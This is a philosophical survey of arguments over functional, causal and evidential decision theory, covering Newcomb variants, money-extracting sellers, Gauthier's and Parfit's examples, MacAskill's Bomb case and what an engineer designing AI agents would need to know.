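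A 2026 essay, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, defends the restriction with an argument from symmetry, in response to a critic's example called Newcomb's Revenge. In the example, an agent may take or leave $1,000, and a predictor adds $1,000,000 if she would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent gets $1,001,000 and an FDT agent gets $1,000. According to the essay, this happens only if the predictor deceives the simulated agent into thinking she faces the ordinary problem. An FDT agent who knew what the simulation was for would take both boxes in it and also get $1,001,000.

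If deception is allowed, one can just as easily invent Newcomb's Apology, where the predictor adds the million if the agent would take one box in the ordinary problem. The figures are then reversed. There are similar pairs of unfair problems, such as a million for everyone who uses CDT and a million for everyone who uses FDT. The essay gives each problem a weight, multiplies each theory's winnings by the weights, and adds them up:

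| Problem | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Reward for using CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Reward for using FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If the two problems in each pair have equal weight, they cancel. Only the fair problem is left, and FDT wins by $999,000 times that problem's weight.

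The argument counters the suspicion that Yudkowsky and Soares excluded unfair problems just to hide FDT's losses, since the exclusion removes CDT's losses too. But equal weights are an assumption about the world. CDT would do as well as FDT if the weight of Newcomb's Revenge exceeded that of Newcomb's Apology by about the weight of Newcomb's problem itself, and only evidence about predictors could rule this out. The essay's table also records what followers of each theory receive, a standard that causal decision theorists reject. One commenter points out that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair by a causal definition of fairness, because it punishes people for choosing the more useful option. Excluding it would remove the only row of the table that doesn't cancel out.

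Another commenter asks why the simulated agent should know about the Revenge, since telling her seems to reveal that she is a simulation. The reply is that she needs to know only that she might be one, and which problems occur. Suppose Fiona cares equally about a small Newcomb's problem, with prizes of $1 and $1,000, and a huge Revenge, with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion. Taking one box in the small problem gains her $999 but loses her $1 billion in the Revenge, so she would take both boxes unless the Revenge were about a million times rarer than the small problem. Even FDT therefore has no answer to a Newcomb's problem in isolation if other predictors may be using that answer for something else. The commenter accepts this but doubts that an AI system should assume its beliefs about the mix of problems are accurate, which the essay's defence requires.

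### Sellers who take money from followers of CDT

Perhaps the theories can at least agree that it is bad to give money away for nothing. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, a seller puts $3 in each box she expects the buyer not to choose, and a buyer who follows CDT loses 25 cents to her on average.

This is an expected loss only on the second or third reading. On the causal reading, the buyer expects to gain at least 50 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the meaning of "expectation" is part of the dispute. However, the buyer agrees with the seller as soon as he has paid, because he can infer from his purchase that the box is probably empty, and he could have foreseen this.

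"Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists" avoids arguing about expectations by adding an earlier choice that leads to a certain loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind himself to refuse on Tuesday, so on Monday he treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to forecast. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents, even though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

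This comes closer to a neutral standard than anything else so far. In Newcomb's problem a two-boxer can say that the million was never available to him, but here the buyer could have declined at no cost on both days. Burgess and Joyce's position is also harder to defend here. People usually justify an agent's change of mind by saying that the agent has lost control of something in the meantime. But the prediction was already complete on Sunday and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday, so the buyer changes his mind only because he treats today's choice differently from tomorrow's.

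The seller can profit from a causal decision theorist without predicting him very accurately. If she is right only 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. Whichever box he buys is then worth 90 cents on average, though he still expects at least one to be worth $1.13. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost. A buyer with a coin she can't predict would do better, but she could watch for coin tosses and empty the boxes if she saw one. A buyer who is a deterministic program with published code can't avoid being predicted.

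He could also say that each choice was the best one available when he made it, and that a theory of choice needn't be judged by how the whole sequence turns out. Oesterheld and Conitzer advise caution about judging theories by several decisions in a row, although they call the single sale a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. Whether a theory should be judged by sequences is a philosophical question, so even the certain loss isn't a completely neutral standard.

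The argument also doesn't show that anyone should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a version of CDT whose user considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that is worst for it. In one set the seller's first box is probably empty, and in another the second box is, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under every set, so he still takes both. The seller's offer therefore gives followers of CDT a strong reason to change something, but they can do so without adopting FDT or EDT.

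### Whether any standard is privileged

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is no fact about which decision theory is best. On this view, people who argue about CDT and EDT are more like programmers arguing about the best programming language than chemists arguing about the structure of benzene. The essay lists eight ways to make "better" precise. One is to consider what would happen if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice. CDT wins by that standard because the miracle would also make the prediction wrong. Another is to compare how well actual agents do when they more often choose what CDT favors with how well they do when they more often choose what EDT favors. EDT wins that comparison. Two others are to imagine the miracle happening earlier, when somebody writes the agent's program, and to ask which programmers produce the richest agents. The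 essay argues that there is nothing left to debate once someone has chosen one of these standards.

The essay tries to weaken our confidence in our intuitions with the example of a man who has fallen off the Empire State Building. According to "Floating Decision Theory", he should float gently to the ground as he passes the fifth floor. He would be better off if he did, but floating isn't one of his options. The essay argues that Newcomb's problem is similar, because we have to treat the choice as free while assuming that the agent can only do what the predictor foresaw. A commenter replies that a theory only has to handle the options an agent really has. That seems right about floating, but the theories disagree about whether an agent in Newcomb's problem really has the option of taking one box with last week's forecast held fixed.

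Another commenter compares decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. Metalworkers, cooks and alchemists each had useful ways of thinking about materials, and it might have seemed that no single way was best until chemists found a far more accurate one. A similar discovery is possible in decision theory, even though several standards compete today. Chemists, however, could test their theories by experiment. In the case of last week's predictor, everybody already agrees about what happens, and the disagreement is about which comparison to make.

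The AI safety researcher Jesse Clifton and a co-author take a position between these two. They argue that "winning" offers very little guidance on its own, whether it means avoiding certain losses, doing well in the long run, having done well so far, or matching our intuitions about particular cases. A good record supports a method only if whatever made it work before still applies, and the record can't establish that by itself. Choosing a standard therefore requires principles that people accept for reasons other than performance. The equal weights in the symmetry argument look like an example, since they seem to rest on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities where there is no reason to favor either side. Clifton and his co-author don't think this requires an objective fact about which principles are correct. People can still reflect on which ones they find most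 compelling, as they do in ethics.

A modest version of the second premise would still hold under anti-realism. An engineer who only wants her agents to end up rich can choose the reading that measures wealth and leave the rest to estimation. But an agent that has already faced one predictor and will face another still has to choose which successor to install now. If the anti-realist is right, no further fact about rationality makes either successor the correct one, even if the agent has a perfect record of every predictor it will ever meet.

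## Rational acts and useful procedures

An engineer who judges her agents by their wealth is answering the question of which procedure an agent should run, which is the question in the first premise of the frequency reduction. Many philosophers agree that some procedures earn more than others, but would reply that CDT and EDT answer a different question, namely which act is rational for someone already facing the boxes.

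MacAskill explains the difference with chess in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but one who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as keeping her queen back early on and valuing rooks above bishops. Similarly, in ethics, act utilitarianism's criterion of rightness is that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, while a utilitarian's decision procedure might be to almost never lie and to be kind to her friends. Someone who has never heard of utilitarianism could in principle meet its criterion every time, and someone who converts to utilitarianism might start meeting it less often.

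In MacAskill's view, CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness for acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly make a claim about procedures, that agents who run FDT get more utility over their lives. If they call an act rational because the best procedure would produce it, they are judging acts indirectly, as a rule-consequentialist judges an act by whether it fits the rules with the best consequences. A follower of CDT can accept all their figures for Newcomb's problem and still think that taking both boxes is the rational act.

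Schwarz agrees, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* he calls it standard lore among decision theorists that being irrational sometimes benefits you. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer who will never trouble you again wants $1 to keep quiet. FDT recommends refusing, as it does in mechanical blackmail. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, since the blackmailer has already arrived and you can't choose never to have met him. But he admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. The essay against FDT relies on the same distinction between dispositions that benefit a person and acts that are rational for her.

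### Gauthier's farmer and Parfit's coconut

Philosophers were arguing about this long before anyone proposed FDT. In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier defended a theory called constrained maximization. A person who follows it keeps mutually beneficial agreements in prisoner's dilemmas and maximizes her own utility everywhere else (Darwall 1986, *Rational Agent, Rational Act*). Gauthier thought the theory was both useful to accept and correct. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out Gauthier's argument in two steps. The first is that it is rational to acquire the disposition to keep such agreements. The second, which is the controversial one, is that once you have the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

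Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) defends it with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ripe next week and his neighbor's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested together. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care what happens to his neighbor. The neighbor is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will help in return. Suppose the farmer believes that a rational person always does whatever will make his life go best from that moment on. Then he knows that he won't return the help, so he can't sincerely say that he will, and he harvests alone.

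The farmer would do best by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it. Gauthier accepts that a person can do both, but not that he can plan to do both, because nobody can sincerely assure someone of help while planning to withhold it. The best plan the farmer can choose is to give his word and keep it, and Gauthier concludes that this gives the farmer a good enough reason to help when the time comes. The neighbor is in much the same position as the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

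Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that it can be rational to give yourself a disposition and irrational to act on it. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, which is rational because threats then no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This achieves nothing, since the robber watched him take the drug and knows what it does. According to Gauthier's theory, burning the manuscripts is still rational, because it results from a disposition that it was in the man's interest to have. Parfit finds that hard to believe.

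Parfit's other main example is set on a desert island, where two people can't hide their intentions from each other. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threatener says he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at one time accepted that it would be rational for the threatened man to keep the coconut and die. He later added that, for this to be rational, the man must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit replies that the disposition might once have saved the man's life. It would then have done him more good than harm overall, so even the revised theory would imply that he should keep the coconut.

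Gauthier could instead require that the disposition benefit its owner at the moment he acts on it. The man would then hand over the coconut. But the farmer whose neighbor has already helped him would also be free to break his word, which is not the conclusion Gauthier wanted.

Parfit also reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier started from the ordinary theory of self-interest, in which an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent, and argued that people who accept this theory should come to believe his theory instead. Kagan objects that the two theories conflict, so if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe. The same objection applies to anyone who argues that FDT is correct because a follower of CDT would want to install something like it.

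### A bomb in the left box

MacAskill's best-known case against FDT, which he calls Bomb, closely resembles Parfit's island. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means slowly burning to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, but nothing there if it took Left. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she expected the agent to take Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

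Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100 and live. MacAskill argues that a follower of FDT takes Left. If her procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, so there would have been no bomb and she would have saved $100.

For this to work, the simulated agent has to see a bomb as well. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, points out that if the simulation sees an empty box, it will simply take it. A real agent who finds a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT also recommends Right. So suppose that the predictor shows the simulation both the bomb and the note. Let *D* be how bad burning to death is for the agent, measured in dollars, and suppose that the predictor is equally likely to err in either direction. Before the prediction, the expected losses from the two policies are:

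Take Left even on seeing a bomb: *D* / 10^24

Take Right on seeing a bomb: (1 − 1/10^24) × $100, which is almost exactly $100

A policy of taking Left is better unless the agent considers burning to death worse than losing about $10^26. At its present size, the world economy would need close to a trillion years to produce that much. If she considers burning as bad as losing $10 billion, the policy costs her a hundredth of a trillionth of a dollar on average. Anyone who thinks that no sum of money could outweigh such a death, including a follower of FDT, should prefer Right even before the prediction.

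MacAskill thinks these sums are irrelevant once the agent has read the note. He proposes a principle called *Guaranteed Payoffs*: if you know exactly what each option will bring you, you should choose the one that brings you the most. An agent who takes Left violates this principle. A strict Bayesian might object that nobody is completely certain of anything, but MacAskill answers that one could state a very similar principle for near-certainty.

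One commenter suspects that the example gets its force from people's poor intuitions about tiny chances of disaster. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and had a one in 10^24 chance of burning them to death, although they take much bigger risks all the time. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This removes the horror, but the disagreement remains. Before the prediction is made, a policy of taking Left is better whenever the predictor errs less than once in 11 cases. A follower of FDT who sees that the fine is in Left will therefore knowingly pay $1,000 to avoid paying $100, even when the predictor is no more accurate than many people.

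### Judging the choice from the prior

Demski defends taking Left with a standard called *prior-optimality*, which ranks policies by their expected utility before the agent observes anything in the problem. By this standard, an agent who burns made an excellent bet and lost. In his comments on the critique, Demski compares someone who complains about this outcome to a gambler who complains about a good bet after seeing how the dice fell.

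He also thinks that nobody should pose a decision problem without explaining how agents come to face it, which he calls the problem's "construction". In Bomb, the construction is the predictor's procedure and failure rate, and it implies that people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. If MacAskill had said only that Left burns you and Right costs $100, a follower of FDT would take Right. According to Demski, this bare choice and Bomb are the same problem under CDT and EDT but very different under FDT.

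Following Guaranteed Payoffs can also leave you worse off. Another commenter, who works at MIRI, imagines a predictor who offers to bet $2 against your $1 on a fair coin. If you win, he pays only if he predicts that you would have paid had you lost. If you lose, you know that paying will cost you $1 and gain you nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to refuse. A good predictor foresees this and never pays you when you win. People who honor the bet gain an average of 50 cents each time, while people who follow the principle gain nothing. The principle also forbids paying the driver in the hitchhiker problem.

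MacAskill replies to Demski with an example about choosing a sandwich. Suppose you used to expect that you would prefer avocado to hummus, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. Avocado is the better choice judged by your earlier beliefs, but you should obviously have the hummus. Demski has a good answer, which is that prior-optimality ranks policies, and even before you tasted anything, "eat whichever I turn out to like" was a better policy than "eat avocado whatever happens". You therefore choose hummus under both standards. The standards conflict only when something depends on how the agent would respond to an observation, as the predictor's choice does in Bomb.

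The sandwich example fails, but MacAskill's more general complaint is harder to dismiss. He doesn't see why a decision theory should be judged by how well an agent does in possible worlds other than her own. The agent facing the bomb knows that she isn't one of the people who will save $100. Demski's gambler has the same kind of knowledge about his dice but, unlike her, he has no decision left to make.

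The agent also has to choose which prior to use when comparing policies. In an invented problem, the construction supplies one. A person who meets a real predictor has held different beliefs at different ages, and a policy that looks best given her beliefs at twenty may look poor given her beliefs at thirty. Demski's demand for a construction helps if someone has arranged the encounter and can state the odds. Otherwise, she still has to decide how much of what she knows to set aside.

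### An agent who doesn't care about her copies

Dai thinks that one version of Bomb does work as an objection to UDT, at least for human beings. If the simulation is conscious and sees what the real agent would see, an agent looking at a bomb can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. Suppose she is disposed to take Left. The simulation always sees a bomb, but the real agent sees one only once in 10^24 cases, so an agent who sees a bomb should be almost certain that she is the simulation.

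If she cares about what happens to the real person, she has a good reason to take Left. She will almost certainly save that person $100, and the chance that she is about to burn is tiny. The comparison is the same as the one from the prior. But if she cares only about herself, Right is better, however unlikely it is that she is real. If she is real, Left will burn her and Right will cost her $100. If she is the simulation, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her.

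UDT can't give this answer, because it works with preferences about how the whole world goes and has no way to mark one of the people in it as "me". So it makes an agent care about her copies as much as herself. Dai considers this a problem for a theory meant for people, who plausibly have selfish preferences of this kind. He sees little reason to build an AI system that has them.

A commenter replies that even the selfish agent would have wanted, before opening her eyes, to bind herself to taking Left. Dai agrees, but says she could answer that she didn't bind herself, and that Right is now the rational choice given what she wants. He isn't sure how to respond to her unless someone can show that her preferences are mistaken. The failure rate and the price are the same as before, so a verdict that seemed to depend on the predictor's accuracy also depends on whom the agent cares about.

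### Global CDT, commitments and games

MacAskill proposes *global CDT*, according to which the right act, disposition, rule or character is the one that causes the best expected results. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act if the other player would use the money badly. Being a person who cooperates can still be right, because other people can often tell what sort of person you are, and those who have cooperated before get more chances to do so. MacAskill doesn't like the phrase "rational irrationality" for this, since it suggests that a single thing is both rational and irrational, when it is the disposition to cooperate that is rational and the act of cooperating that is irrational.

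In Bomb, global CDT implies that the agent should be disposed to take Left until the predictor has run her simulation. Afterwards the disposition can only do harm, so the agent should get rid of it if she can. But if the predictor could foresee that the agent would get rid of it, the agent never had the useful disposition. The farmer faces the same difficulty. To benefit from the disposition, the agent has to be someone who won't drop it when it becomes harmful, and her act will then be a mistake by global CDT's standard.

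Demski points out that one can also ask which *output* an algorithm should return when its input shows a bomb. If a different output would also have changed the simulation's choice, global CDT favors the output "Left". The agent would then act wrongly by carrying out the right output. MacAskill could accept this as another case where global CDT evaluates two things differently, but an agent facing the boxes can't return one output and act on another.

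The proposal to recast FDT as a theory of commitment gives her a reason to take Left without calling it rational: she is keeping a general commitment she made earlier, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. This goes further than global CDT. Suppose the predictor from counterfactual mugging asks someone for $100 after she has lost the coin toss, and she has never thought about such cases before. No disposition she adopts now can win her the $10,000, so global CDT favors refusing. Under the general commitment she pays, since she would have been glad to agree to the gamble beforehand. However, a follower of CDT who makes a commitment today has no causal reason to let it cover predictions made yesterday. The proposal's defense is that nobody has yet predicted people closely enough for this to matter, an empirical claim that could be checked by counting such predictions.

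The essay on pragmatic FDT treats Bomb as a game in which taking Right is like paying a ransom. A company that never pays will occasionally lose its data to an extortionist who wrongly expected it to pay, but the policy usually keeps extortionists away. The comparison makes FDT's advice to take Left look less strange, although the predictor in Bomb is dead and has no interest in the money. But game theorists use two standards, as Demski explains. A player can look for the plan that is best from the start of the game, or she can also require that it be best from every later point she might reach. In Bomb, an agent takes Left under the first standard and Right under the second.

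If burning is less bad than losing $10^26, the accounts compare as follows:

| Account | Best disposition before the prediction | Choice on seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| FDT | Take Left | Left is rational |
| Gauthier's early view | Take Left | Left is rational because the disposition was |
| Global CDT | Take Left | Right is rational |
| FDT as commitment | Take Left | Right may be the rational act, but she keeps her commitment and takes Left |
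| FDT as a game | Take Left | Left follows the winning policy, and the word "rational" doesn't settle whether to judge the policy or the act |

They all agree about the disposition. Suppose 10^24 people of each disposition have faced the predictor. About one of those disposed to take Left burned to death, and nearly all of those disposed to take Right lost $100. Even if an agent who finds a bomb in front of her knew these frequencies exactly, she would still have to decide whether to judge her choice by how people with her disposition do on average or by what it will do to her now, and more data could not settle that question.

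### What a builder needs to know

The engineer may feel she can ignore all this, because she will never stand in front of the boxes herself and only wants to know which program to write. For her purposes, the first premise is true.

MacAskill answers that the engineer won't end up choosing CDT, EDT or FDT. He doesn't run any of them himself and is glad of it, because no brain could do the calculations at every moment. He relies on rules of thumb, and even when he does work out an expected value, he leaves out most of the possible acts and states of the world, since including them would take years. He expects the best program for an AI system to be similarly messy and to depend on the available computing power and the world it will work in. If he is right, good estimates of how often predictors turn up would help the engineer choose between collections of shortcuts, perhaps none of which would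 count as a decision theory.

An engineer can also change what the agent wants. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a woman and her clone get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. But suppose she cares as much about her clone's sentence as her own, and so wants to minimize their total. Her silence cuts the total from ten years to two if the clone is silent and leaves it at ten if the clone confesses, so she stays silent while still following CDT. In the same way, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer. An engineer who compared decision theories while holding the agent's preferences fixed could therefore miss the best design.

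The best procedure also depends on what the person choosing it knows, even if nothing else about the case changes. If MacAskill didn't know what was in the long-dead predictor's boxes, he would hope that his child followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and the child didn't, he would hope that the child followed CDT, since the child would then take both boxes and gain the extra money.

Demski might reply that FDT describes which output would be best for a given input, however the agent arrives at it, and was never meant as a program to run at every moment. A messy program could then be good because it usually returns what FDT recommends. But this makes FDT a criterion of rightness for outputs, and the engineer needs a reason to prefer it to the criteria that CDT and EDT supply.

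The engineer may also want to build an agent that thinks about what is rational and acts on its conclusions. If it concludes that Right is the rational choice in Bomb, the predictor will foresee this, and the agent will lose $100. She could instead design it to believe that Left is rational, or to take Left while believing that it shouldn't. She can work out from the frequencies and the stakes how much each design would earn, but not whether Left is rational, because, as Parfit says about accepting Gauthier's theory, a belief can be in our interests and still be false.
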